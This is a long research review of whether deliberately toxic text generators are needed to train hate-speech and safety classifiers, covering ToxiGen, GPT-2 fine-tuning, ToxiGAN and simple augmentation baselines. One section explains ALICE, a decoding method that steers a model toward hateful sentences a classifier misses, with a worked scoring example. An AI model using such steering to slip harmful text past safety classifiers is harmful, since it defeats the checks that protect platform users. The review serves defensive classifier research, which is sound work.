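# Are deliberately harmful generators necessary for training better safety classifiers?

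## What safety classifiers learn from, and what "necessary" could mean

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or acceptable. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and AI companies use them to check what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. Most classifiers learn from examples, so developers must find or make many examples of the hate speech, threats or dangerous instructions that the classifier should catch.

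Researchers now often use a language model, called a generator, to write the examples, which are called synthetic data. Some generators are ordinary chatbots. Others are trained on hateful text, which makes them write more of it, and a few researchers have put such models online as a resource for defenders. The practice became a public controversy in June 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hundreds of researchers condemned its deployment in a statement that The Gradient reported. Whether defenders need models like it depends on how classifiers learn, how people measure them, and what is wrong with the existing examples.

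### From labelled examples to a decision

Training begins with texts that people have labelled harmful or acceptable under a written policy. A training program adjusts the model's parameters until its scores match most of the labels. The finished classifier can then score unlabelled texts, say, between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safeguard in which the classifier updates its score with each token (a word or word fragment) of the reply, and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text.

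A classifier trained this way never receives the policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it has to infer the rule from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If every hateful example contains a slur and no harmless one does, the rule "contains a slur" fits the data perfectly, even if the policy defines hate differently.

### Reading the scores

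A classifier's apparent performance depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all posts that are harmful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average 0.7% were hateful, and the share was under 2% in every language and country. Other harms are rarer still. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content and 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity.

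At the Twitter rate, 700 of 100,000 posts are hateful and 99,300 are not. Suppose a classifier flags 560 of the hateful posts and 1,986 of the others, and someone then tests it at the same threshold on 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts.

| | Random posts | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 560 of 700 | 400 of 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,986 of 99,300 | 10 of 500 |
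| Recall (share of harmful items flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of harmless items flagged) | 2% | 2% |
| Precision (share of flagged items that are harmful) | 22% | 98% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.35 | 0.88 |

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, nearly four in five of the classifier's flags on random posts are wrong, because harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones. To make half its flags correct without missing more hate, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.56%.

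AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC does not change with the base rate, it is useful for comparing classifiers across datasets but a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face.

False alarms can outnumber correct detections in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a classifier that graded web documents for harm. Of 975 documents the classifier had graded "severe", the re-check confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including safety data sheets, source code and domain-registration records. Operators who care about false alarms therefore measure them on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's live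 chatbot by 0.38 percentage points.

### Why harmful examples are hard to get

Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 tweets from Kenya and found 31 hateful ones. Even at a base rate of 0.7%, collecting 1,000 hateful posts by random sampling means labelling about 143,000. Few teams can afford to label that many. The five datasets used in *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2021) were much smaller, with between 6,000 and 53,000 examples each, of which only 1,000 to 6,000 were hateful.

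The work is also unpleasant. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) reports survey results in which moderators who encountered distressing content daily had more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who encountered it less often. The survey cannot prove that the content caused the distress, though that seems likely. The resulting labels are unreliable too. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that people disagree about what counts as abuse, especially when it is subtle.

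Most researchers get around the rarity of hate speech by searching where they expect to find it. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed the field and found that all existing social media datasets relied on such shortcuts, usually a keyword search or a list of accounts already known for hateful posts. Searches for slurs mostly miss implicit hate, which contains no slurs or profanity.

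Training data is also skewed because posts that name a minority group are disproportionately hostile, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as evidence of hostility. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) cites one dataset in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic text. A classifier trained on that dataset may well flag a harmless post about a synagogue's opening hours.

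Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that safety training makes chatbots' bad replies rarer, which worsens the shortage of examples for training the next detector.

### Good results that do not travel

Developers usually test a classifier on data held back from its own dataset, which shares the quirks of the data used for training. In a cross-dataset test, they use data that somebody else collected in another way, and scores tend to drop. Yin and Zubiaga describe drops of more than 30 F1 points (on a scale of 100) for models that had led the field, and of 2 to 30 points for BERT, a language model that many later classifiers build on.

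In one widely used Twitter dataset, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could score well by recognising their writing styles. The same dataset also associated words such as "football" and "announcer" with hate. Datasets define hate differently, too. One set of guidelines counted a racist or sexist slur as evidence of hate, while another told annotators that an offensive word was not enough to decide the question. A classifier trained under one rule will do badly when tested under the other, and more data labelled under the first rule will not help.

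Tonneau and colleagues compared how publicly available classifiers perform on test datasets and in real conditions. They used average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of short test cases for known weaknesses), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that fall is the base-rate effect from the table above, since precision drops when harmful posts become rarer, even if the classifier ranks posts equally well. Another part comes from classifiers confusing hateful posts with merely offensive ones, which are rude but aimed at no group. Merely offensive posts took up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring places in each sample.

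The evidence is mixed on whether more examples would fix this. *DefVerify* (2024) describes an experiment that cut one dataset's hateful examples from 17,740 to 1,687 and kept all 15,184 of the others. The resulting classifier did clearly worse on other datasets, but the cut changed both the number and the proportion of hateful examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Tonneau and colleagues compared 12 languages and countries and found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance on random tweets. Performance did correlate (0.76) with how closely the groups covered in the training literature matched the groups that people really attack. Twelve data points are few, but the finding suggests that having many examples isn't enough, and that synthetic data is useful if it covers what the existing data misses.

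### Where examples come from

Text found online is the oldest source of training examples, and it is still the reference point because it is what a platform's classifier will be used on. People can also write examples to fool a classifier, and developers then retrain it on the ones that got through. This is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that a system handles wrongly, which models can also do. A generator can write text in bulk, or a developer can steer it to write text that a particular classifier gets wrong.

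Hartvigsen and colleagues did both of the last two when they built ToxiGen, a dataset of short statements about 13 minority groups. They gave GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, sets of example sentences and collected 260,012 new ones. For another 14,174, they chose each word partly by its probability under GPT-3 and partly by how far it moved a classifier toward the wrong label. Toxic prompts thus led to toxic statements that the classifier labeled harmless, and harmless prompts led to statements that it labeled toxic. Their comparison with earlier datasets shows how much a dataset's contents depend on its source.

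| Dataset | Source | Size | Free of slurs and profanity | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Twitter | 24,802 | 30.2% | 5.0% |
| Founta (2018) | Twitter | 80,000 | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| DynaHate (2021) | People writing against a classifier | 41,134 | 83.3% | 53.9% |
| ToxiGen (2022) | GPT-3, partly steered | 274,186 | 98.2% | 50.1% |

The last figure for ToxiGen calls for some caution because it includes any statement whose prompt asked for hate as hateful. People had also already produced a dataset in which most of the hate was implicit without using a generator, though it was about a seventh the size of ToxiGen.

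Generators also depend on human-written examples, called seed data, for training or prompting, and gaps in those examples can carry over into the output. Developers may add the output to a human-labelled training set, which is called augmentation, or use it to replace human examples altogether, which is a much harder test of the synthetic data. If machines wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote all the harmless ones, the classifier may learn to tell machine text from human text, which is called provenance detection. It could then appear highly accurate but miss hateful text written by people.

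### Three kinds of generator

An ordinary model, meaning one that anyone might use, can be prompted to write harmful text. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open-source models wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples to train a guard for AI agents. But Kath and colleagues report that some commercial models refuse to write certain kinds of abuse while others readily comply, and these refusals leave gaps in the resulting dataset.

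A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. AI companies normally keep such models internal. The makers of a purpose-built toxic generator go further and train it on hateful or abusive text so that it produces more of the same. Wullach and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early open language model, training one copy on the hateful examples in each dataset and another on the rest.

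The boundaries are not always clear in practice. Deshpande and colleagues altered the internal state of ordinary open models during text generation, which pushed the output towards toxicity or other faults without any retraining. Detectors trained on this output beat detectors trained on prompted text for three of the four faults studied, but in only 41 of the 136 configurations tried, partly because stronger alterations made the text more repetitive.

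### Three claims in one question

"Are deliberately harmful generators necessary?" runs together claims that can be true or false separately.

One possible meaning is that classifiers need harmful synthetic data at all. Wullach and colleagues come close to claiming this. They found generated hate speech preferable to human-labelled examples from other datasets, and sometimes to examples from the same dataset. An experiment with and without synthetic data can show that it helps, but necessity also requires that no practical alternative works well enough. Alternatives include more careful human collection and a model that applies a written policy directly, with no training examples of the harm in question. OpenAI offers such a model, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat it. Some of the benefit of synthetic data may also come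 from its harmless half, which can be written without a harmful model. For every harmful subcategory in its training data, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs the harmful text with a benign version that keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary and changes only the intent or framing.

A different claim is that the harmful text must come from a deliberately harmful model. ToxiGen counts against the strictest version of this claim, since it used GPT-3, a general-purpose model that was not built to produce hate. A weaker version remains possible, because ordinary models may become unable to supply certain kinds of examples as they refuse more requests. A fair test would train identical classifiers on equal amounts of text from each kind of generator, then test them on human-written data that none of the generators had used. The answer will also depend on whether "deliberately harmful" includes helpful-only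 models, whose developers left out refusals on purpose but did not train the models to be abusive.

A separate claim is that somebody must publish the model. Even if a company needed a helpful-only model to write its examples, it could release only the finished classifier. It could also release the examples, or offer gated access, giving the model only to applicants it has checked or who accept its terms. Anyone arguing for open publication therefore has to show that outside defenders need the generator itself, and that they need it on terms anyone can meet, including attackers.

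## Training a generator on hate speech to enlarge a dataset

The most direct use of a purpose-built toxic generator is to enlarge a small dataset. Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, expanded 25 threats from a collection of Wikipedia comments to 500, using GPT-2 and seven simpler techniques. Cao and Lee (2020), in *HateGAN*, used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the generator's text from real text while the generator learns to produce text that the second network classifies as real. Their synthetic tweets raised F1 for hate speech by an average of 5% across several classifiers.

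A cheaper method might get the same improvement from the same posts, though.

### How the method works

Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020), in *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, used the idea to produce a million sentences. Their follow-up, *Fight Fire with Fire*, keeps almost the same procedure:

1. Take a human-labelled dataset, hold back a fifth of it for testing, and split the rest into hateful and harmless posts. These posts are the seed data.
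2. Fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones, that is, continue its training on those posts alone. Five datasets gave ten generators, each with 764 million parameters.
3. Sample a large number of sentences from each generator, up to 30 tokens long and with no prompt. In the 2020 work, every generator wrote 600,000.
4. Train a BERT classifier on the same seed data and use it as a filter. In 2020 the team kept the 100,000 top-scoring sentences from each generator. In *Fight Fire with Fire* they set a threshold of 0.7 (out of 1) for hateful sentences, which removed about two thirds of them.
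5. Add equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences to the seed data, and train the final classifier on the mixture.

The generators' hateful output shared little wording with the seed posts, scoring between 0.05 and 0.12 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording on which 1 means identical texts. Many sentences were still mislabelled after filtering. Wullach and colleagues read 1,000 of the filtered sentences and judged 65% of those labelled hateful to be hateful, and 86% of those labelled harmless to be harmless.

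The synthetic data still helped, at least with a weak classifier. The 2020 experiments used a small neural network that, unlike BERT, had no general language training. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it found only 15% of the hate speech. With synthetic data added, it found 43%, and F1 rose from 17 to 47 (out of 100), while precision hardly changed. These figures are averages over ten pairs of datasets.

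### The results of *Fight Fire with Fire*

In the follow-up, Wullach and colleagues tested whether stronger classifiers would benefit too, using BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on the same five datasets. In the within-dataset tests, they trained and tested on a single dataset and compared adding synthetic examples to the training data with adding human-labelled examples from the other four datasets. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. The table shows the average relative change in F1 against the same classifier without additions.

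| Classifier | Within dataset: 10,000 synthetic | Within dataset: 240,000 synthetic | Within dataset: human examples from elsewhere | Cross-dataset: 240,000 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +8.1% | +10.1% | +7.0% | +10.5% |
| RoBERTa | +7.0% | +13.2% | +5.2% | +6.7% |
| ALBERT | +1.1% | +3.1% | −0.7% | +31.7% |

Most of the improvement came from higher recall. ALBERT's large cross-dataset gain came mainly from one test set, where its F1 rose from 29 to 62.

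The paper's boldest claim is that generated examples can be better than human-labelled ones. Its measurements support this for human examples taken from other datasets. Adding 10,000 synthetic sentences improved results more than adding the human examples in 10 of the 15 combinations of classifier and dataset, and adding 240,000 did so in 14. But authorship was not the only difference between the additions. Half of the synthetic sentences were labelled hateful, while most of the human examples were harmless. The synthetic sentences also imitated the dataset used for the test, including its topics and its definition of hate, whereas the human examples came with four other definitions. A fairer reading is that added text helps more when it matches the test data. New human posts, collected and labelled in the same way as the test set, might well have done better than either.

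The claim is much weaker for human examples from the same dataset. It rests on five of the 15 cross-dataset trials. In those five, a classifier trained on four other datasets plus synthetic text beat one trained on the target dataset's own human examples, but the other datasets also gave it tens of thousands of human-labelled posts. In two of the five, it was already ahead without synthetic text, and in a third it won by only 0.3 points. In a fourth, the published scores without synthetic text are identical to the within-dataset scores, apparently because of a copying error, so readers can't tell what the synthetic text contributed. That leaves one trial, BERT on SemEval, where adding synthetic text raised F1 from 52.8 to 65.9, compared with 60.5 for training on SemEval's own examples.

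Both of the team's papers also lack a test of what would happen if the developer just repeated the hateful posts or changed a few words in them.

### Copies and word edits

Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, ran one of those checks. They drew 500 or 2,000 human-labelled posts from each of four datasets, half offensive and half not, and added 2,000 synthetic posts from GPT-2. They tried four ways of steering the generator, including a separate generator for each class, and repeated every experiment ten times. They compared the results with oversampling, which means training the classifier on extra copies of the posts it already has.

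The table gives RoBERTa's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), averaged over all 16 combinations of training and test set.

| Added to the human posts | Starting from 500 | Starting from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| Copies | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| Text from one generator per class | 73.6 | 75.8 |

With 500 human posts, adding generated posts helped, but adding copies of the human posts did slightly better on average and in 13 of the 16 combinations. With 2,000 human posts, neither helped overall. Increasing the number of human posts from 500 to 2,000 helped more than adding 2,000 synthetic ones. Casula and Tonelli concluded that the gains were unreliable and advised against the method for this task.

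Casula and Tonelli's results don't flatly contradict those of Wullach and colleagues, who added up to 120 times as much text. The balance of the original data probably matters as much as the amount of text added. Casula and Tonelli balanced their seed data before they began, so their synthetic text could not help by correcting a shortage of offensive examples. In most of the datasets that Wullach and colleagues used, harmless posts far outnumbered hateful ones, so adding equal amounts of hateful and harmless synthetic text made the training set much more balanced.

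The 2023 study also examined which words a classifier would learn to associate with offence. In one dataset, a common swear word rose from the 10,203rd most informative word to the 4th, which is reasonable. But "gay", "woman" and "jews" also became more strongly tied to the offensive class in several set-ups, as did neutral words such as "people". Human-collected datasets already have this bias, and the generator can make it worse. On HateCheck, classifiers that started from 500 posts got worse at recognising harmless uses of slurs, such as a group's reclaimed names for itself. Oversampling had the same effect, so generators aren't the only cause.

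Generators may be most useful for writing about groups that the seed data barely covers, an advantage that average scores would not show. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with 1,000 human-labelled posts and about 30,000 synthetic ones, scoring hate against seven kinds of target separately. They compared the generators with Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a program that swaps in synonyms and randomly inserts, moves or deletes words. EDA needs no generator and almost no computing power.

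EDA raised F1 for hate from 65.2 to 71.4, and no generator matched that. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, the 2025 version of the study, added the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which reached 70.9 at best. When the results were split by target, generators beat EDA only for hate about age, the least represented category. The gap was much wider on HateCheck, where EDA scored between 40 and 64 for the seven groups and the best generator for each group scored between 24 and 46.

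Mixing EDA with generated text did better than either alone in some tests. A mixture of half EDA and half text from T5, an open Google model fine-tuned on the seed posts, gave an F1 of 72.2, the best in the 2024 study. On HateCheck, the same mixture did worse than EDA alone for every group. A mixture that used text from Meta's OPT beat EDA alone on HateCheck for all seven groups, by up to 11 points, but did worse than EDA alone on ordinary posts. To choose between these options, a developer would have to know in advance which test resembled real traffic.

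*PersonaHate* (2026) addresses coverage at a larger scale with a pipeline that generates text from personas. The pipeline produced 791,000 labelled samples, of which 67,000, balanced across target groups, were selected for training.

### ToxiGAN's adversarial generators

The most elaborate recent version of the method is ToxiGAN, which Li, Fillies and Paschke published in January 2026. Because chatbots with safety training tend to refuse to write toxic text, or soften it, ToxiGAN uses a language model to write only neutral text and trains small networks to write the toxic text.

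Each kind of toxicity in a dataset, such as racism or sexism, has its own generator, which first learns from real posts of that kind. A single discriminator then learns to sort texts into the kinds of toxicity, neutral text and generated text. In ordinary adversarial training, the generator would then adjust until the discriminator classified its output as real posts. Two common problems are that the generator produces little besides a few sentences that pass as real (mode collapse), and that its output drifts towards bland text that no longer fits the label (semantic drift).

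The neutral text is there to prevent both. A language model, such as Llama 3.2, writes it in the style of real harmless posts from the dataset, and the discriminator helps choose the most clearly neutral posts as models. The generator's training then alternates between two steps:

- In the toxicity step, the generator moves away from neutral language. A separate program turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. For a generated sentence *s*, training lowers the largest cosine similarity between the vector of *s* and that of any neutral text.
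- In the authenticity step, the generator moves towards real posts. Training lowers 1 − *D*(*s*), where *D*(*s*) is the discriminator's probability that *s* is a real post of the intended kind.

On its own, the first step would reward any text unlike a neutral post, including gibberish. The second step moves the output back towards recognisable hate. Li and colleagues alternate the steps because the two quantities change at different rates during training, so one could dominate the other in a fixed weighted sum.

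To test the result, the researchers kept half of each training set and replaced the other half with synthetic text. The table shows F1 scores for the hateful classes, BERT's first and RoBERTa's second. Back-translation paraphrases a post by translating it into German and back.

| Second half of the training set | Twitter | Discord | Twitter and Gab | Reddit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1 / 71.2 | 26.7 / 29.2 | 34.6 / 39.6 | 46.5 / 45.6 | 44.0 / 46.4 |
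| Copies | 68.3 / 71.7 | 27.8 / 29.5 | 35.1 / 39.0 | 47.2 / 46.2 | 44.6 / 46.6 |
| EDA | 71.9 / 71.3 | 26.3 / 29.3 | 36.0 / 40.6 | 47.2 / 46.8 | 45.4 / 47.0 |
| Back-translation | 73.4 / 72.8 | 27.0 / 29.4 | 34.7 / 40.9 | 47.5 / 45.9 | 45.6 / 47.2 |
| Mistral, shown five examples | 71.5 / 71.7 | 28.0 / 28.2 | 36.1 / 44.2 | 46.6 / 47.5 | 45.5 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4o, tailored prompts | 72.6 / 73.4 | 27.5 / 28.7 | 29.3 / 39.1 | 46.2 / 46.6 | 43.9 / 47.0 |
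| ToxiGAN | 72.2 / 72.8 | 29.7 / 31.0 | 36.9 / 41.6 | 47.8 / 48.3 | 46.7 / 48.4 |
| The real posts | 69.7 / 72.5 | 28.5 / 30.7 | 37.7 / 42.6 | 49.7 / 49.4 | 46.4 / 48.8 |

ToxiGAN has the best average of the synthetic methods with both classifiers, leading the next best by 1.1 points with BERT and 0.5 with RoBERTa. On the Twitter data, it scores below back-translation with BERT and below GPT-4o with RoBERTa. The neutral text seems to matter, because BERT's average fell from 46.7 to 44.3 when both the neutral text and the toxicity step were removed.

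The bottom row is a reason for caution about all of these numbers. On the Twitter data, BERT did better with back-translated paraphrases of half the posts than with the other half of the real posts. Paraphrases can hardly contain more information about hate than new posts do, so the score must partly reflect something else, such as class balance or the effect of slightly noisy text on training. Li and colleagues also ran no cross-dataset tests, where synthetic data is supposed to be most useful.

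The chatbots' poor results are weak evidence that ordinary models can't generate suitable training examples. Li and colleagues attribute the results to safety training, which is plausible for GPT-4o. But their other ordinary models were small, including a Llama with 1 billion parameters and the "nano" version of GPT-4.1, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026.

### When augmentation helps

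The amount of seed data has the clearest effect on how much generated examples help. Gains are largest when hateful examples are very few or far outnumbered by harmless ones. In Casula and Tonelli's experiments, the gains had nearly vanished by the time the seed data reached 2,000 posts balanced between the two classes.

The strength of the classifier also matters, and the best evidence for this comes from the method's inventors. *Generative AI for Hate Speech Detection* (Pendzel, Wullach and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cross-dataset test with five classifiers that other teams had already specialised for toxic language. The table shows their F1 averaged over the five test sets.

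| Classifier | Without synthetic data | With 240,000 synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| HateXplain | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| ToxDect | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| RoBERTa-Toxicity | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| HateBERT | 66.7 | 63.0 |

The weaker a classifier was at the start, the more it gained, and the strongest got worse on all five test sets. Five classifiers are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, and the gap between weak and strong classifiers would narrow somewhat by chance. Still, F1 fell in 14 of the 25 tests, and Pendzel and colleagues acknowledged that their results agreed with Casula and Tonelli's finding of inconsistent results.

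The researchers put more weight on recall, which rose by 24% on average while precision fell by 10%, because they argue that missed hate speech does more damage than a false alarm. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms there are. In the worst case for precision, RoBERTa-Toxicity on the Founta tweets, recall rose from 42% to 57% and precision fell from 67% to 40%. Those figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about four times as many harmless posts as before. On a platform where under 1% of posts are hateful, the share of flagged posts that were actually hateful would drop by roughly two thirds. An operator can also raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold, so synthetic data is worth using only if it adds fewer false alarms for the same gain in recall.

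### New words, old labels

A generator such as GPT-2 can supply words that its seed data lacks, because GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text before any fine-tuning. Wullach and colleagues found that the synthetic hate speech contained terms, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", that never occurred in the original posts. In the experiment with 25 threats, GPT-2's text increased the overlap with a list of offensive words by 260%, against 84% for the next best technique.

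The labels have no comparable outside source, because the filter learns what hate is from the same seed posts as the generator. If those posts contain no veiled hostility, the filter will probably give a veiled insult a low score and discard it, even when the generator writes a good one. The sentences it keeps therefore express the same kinds of hate as the seed posts, in a larger vocabulary. Wullach and colleagues believe that their method mainly adds vocabulary, and they note that existing models have trouble with sarcasm and implicit hate.

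Juuti and colleagues reported AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, as well as F1, so their results can help separate new information from a change of emphasis. For a simple classifier based on short strings of characters, adding GPT-2's text raised macro-F1 by 16 points but left AUC almost unchanged, at 0.969 compared with 0.973 without any additions. The classifier had already been ranking threats well but giving them scores below the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off might have raised F1 as much.

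BERT did learn to rank better, with an AUC of 0.816 from the 25 threats alone, 0.898 with copies of them and 0.964 with GPT-2's text. But inserting a random harmless sentence into each copy, which adds no new threats, gave 0.956. Combining GPT-2 with two simpler techniques gave the best result, 0.977. The generator therefore helped, but most of the improvement was possible without one.

The target-group study supports the same conclusion. Two annotators checked samples of the synthetic posts and found that none of those from one T5 set-up could pass for human writing. Classifiers trained with that set-up's text still reached an F1 of 70.0, as high as with any other generator in the 2024 version. Nonsense can't teach a classifier much about hate, but it may stop the classifier from memorising its few real examples, which would also explain why EDA's scrambled sentences work so well.

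Even where synthetic text helps, the generator may not need to be fine-tuned on hate speech. Pendzel and colleagues compared 240,000 sentences from their fine-tuned generators with the same number from ToxiGen, which was made by prompting an ordinary GPT-3. F1 fell by 0.2% with the fine-tuned generators' sentences and by 14% with ToxiGen's, but ToxiGen's subtle statements about minorities also resemble the test tweets much less. The 2025 version of the target-group study offers a closer comparison, because it used the same models and seed posts for both methods. Some generators were fine-tuned on the seed posts, and others were only given three of them in a prompt. Prompting led to a higher F1 for hate in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four with Llama 3.1, although many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

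## Prompting an ordinary model to write implicit hate

GPT-3, a general-purpose model, wrote the statements in ToxiGen, the best-known dataset of machine-written hate. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected about 10,000 toxic statements and 10,000 benign ones for each of 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. A classifier therefore can't do well on the data by treating a group's name as a sign of hate. It can't rely on slurs or profanity either, because the statements contain almost none.

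The researchers collected benign examples from blog posts and news articles, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave some of the benign sentences to GPT-3, read its output, added the best sentences to the pool, and repeated this until they had 20 to 50 for each group. They expanded the toxic sets in the same way. For each new statement, a program then picked five examples at random and presented them as a list, and GPT-3 added one more item. This process produced more than a quarter of a million statements from perhaps a thousand examples.

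### Steering sentences past a classifier

A classifier learns little from text that it already handles well. The 14,174 statements that the team steered towards a classifier's mistakes came from a method called ALICE, which gives each candidate token a weighted score:

score(*w*) = λ₁ log *P*(*w*) + λ₂ log *C*(*w*)

Here *w* is a candidate next token, and *P*(*w*) is GPT-3's probability for it. *C*(*w*) is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, given the text so far plus *w*. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 0.5. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT specialised for abusive language.

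Suppose the prompt is benign, so "toxic" is the wrong label, and the sentence so far is "the gardeners spent the morning". The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next word | *P*(*w*) | *C*(*w*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| planting | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.5 × (−0.51) + 0.5 × (−3.91) = −2.21 |
| digging | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.5 × (−1.39) + 0.5 × (−3.22) = −2.30 |
| killing | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 × (−3.00) + 0.5 × (−0.92) = −1.96 |
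| murder | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.5 × (−6.91) + 0.5 × (−0.51) = −3.71 |

GPT-3 alone would usually write "planting". The combined score is highest for "killing", and the sentence might then continue with "weeds", making it harmless but likely to trigger a classifier that reacts to single words. The classifier would rate "murder" as even more toxic, but the word is ungrammatical here, so GPT-3's low probability for it rules it out. ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step and extends all of them, up to 30 tokens. It considered only GPT-3's 100 most likely tokens, because OpenAI's interface limited access to the other probabilities.

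After a toxic prompt, *C*(*w*) becomes the probability HateBERT gives to "harmless". The aim is a hateful sentence that HateBERT misses, but the score rises just as much if the sentence really does become harmless. In a test with 125 prompts, 26.4% of ALICE's sentences fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% from ordinary sampling. But ALICE's sentences were also less harmful after toxic prompts, where annotators gave them an average harm rating of 2.97 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for ordinary sampling. ALICE does still find veiled hate. In a larger sample, HateBERT missed 59% of the ALICE sentences that annotators judged toxic, compared with 27% of the other toxic sentences.

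### Better scores, mostly on machine-written text

Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained HateBERT and a RoBERTa classifier on ToxiGen and tested them on three human-written datasets. Social Bias Frames consists of social media posts, the Implicit Hate Corpus comes from tweets by US extremist groups, and DynaHate contains text people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows their AUC.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
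|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on every test, which is good evidence that classifiers can learn something about human hate from prompted text. The gains did not depend on the dataset's full size, since the training set combined ALICE's sentences with an equal number of ordinary ones and had at most about 28,000 statements, a tenth of ToxiGen.

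The "before" results come from the same classifier with no extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that the synthetic text was as good as human text. A stricter test would have been to train another copy on an equal number of human-written examples. The researchers could have trained on Social Bias Frames and tested on DynaHate, or the reverse, since each has more than 40,000 items, roughly half of them hateful and most of them free of slurs.

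The scores on ToxiGen's own test set are far higher than the rest. Classifiers usually do better on test data from their own dataset, but these also seem to have learned traces of the generation method. HateBERT trained only on ALICE's sentences had an AUC of 1.00 on ALICE's test sentences but only 0.80 on those from ordinary sampling. When trained on ordinary samples, it scored 0.95 on ordinary test sentences and 0.80 on ALICE's. The same model had written both halves, about the same groups. The examples in the prompts may also have influenced the style of the generated sentences. The toxic examples came from forums and the benign ones from blogs and news, so a classifier could partly separate toxic from benign sentences by style.

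### Labels that come from the prompt

ToxiGen labels each text by what its prompt was meant to produce, but GPT-3 did not always produce it. Hartvigsen and colleagues had annotators check two samples. The table shows how often the annotators' judgments matched the labels.

| Sample | Method | Toxic prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 prompts, each used with both methods | Ordinary sampling | 67.7% | 95.2% |
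| | ALICE | 40.3% | 92.1% |
| 8,960 statements drawn at random | Ordinary sampling | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| | ALICE | 66.9% | 93.2% |

Results from the two samples differ on whether ALICE makes the labels less accurate. The smaller sample had only 62 toxic prompts but compared the methods on identical prompts, which the larger one did not. The larger sample gives a better estimate of the error rate, which was nearly four in ten for toxic labels. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) applied the ToxiGen project's own cut-off to these 8,960 statements and counted 3,368 (38%) as hateful, whereas half of ToxiGen is hateful according to the prompt labels.

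The paper's abstract gives a more favourable figure, that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. That figure apparently covers only statements that annotators had already judged toxic, so it doesn't measure how often a toxic prompt produced a toxic statement.

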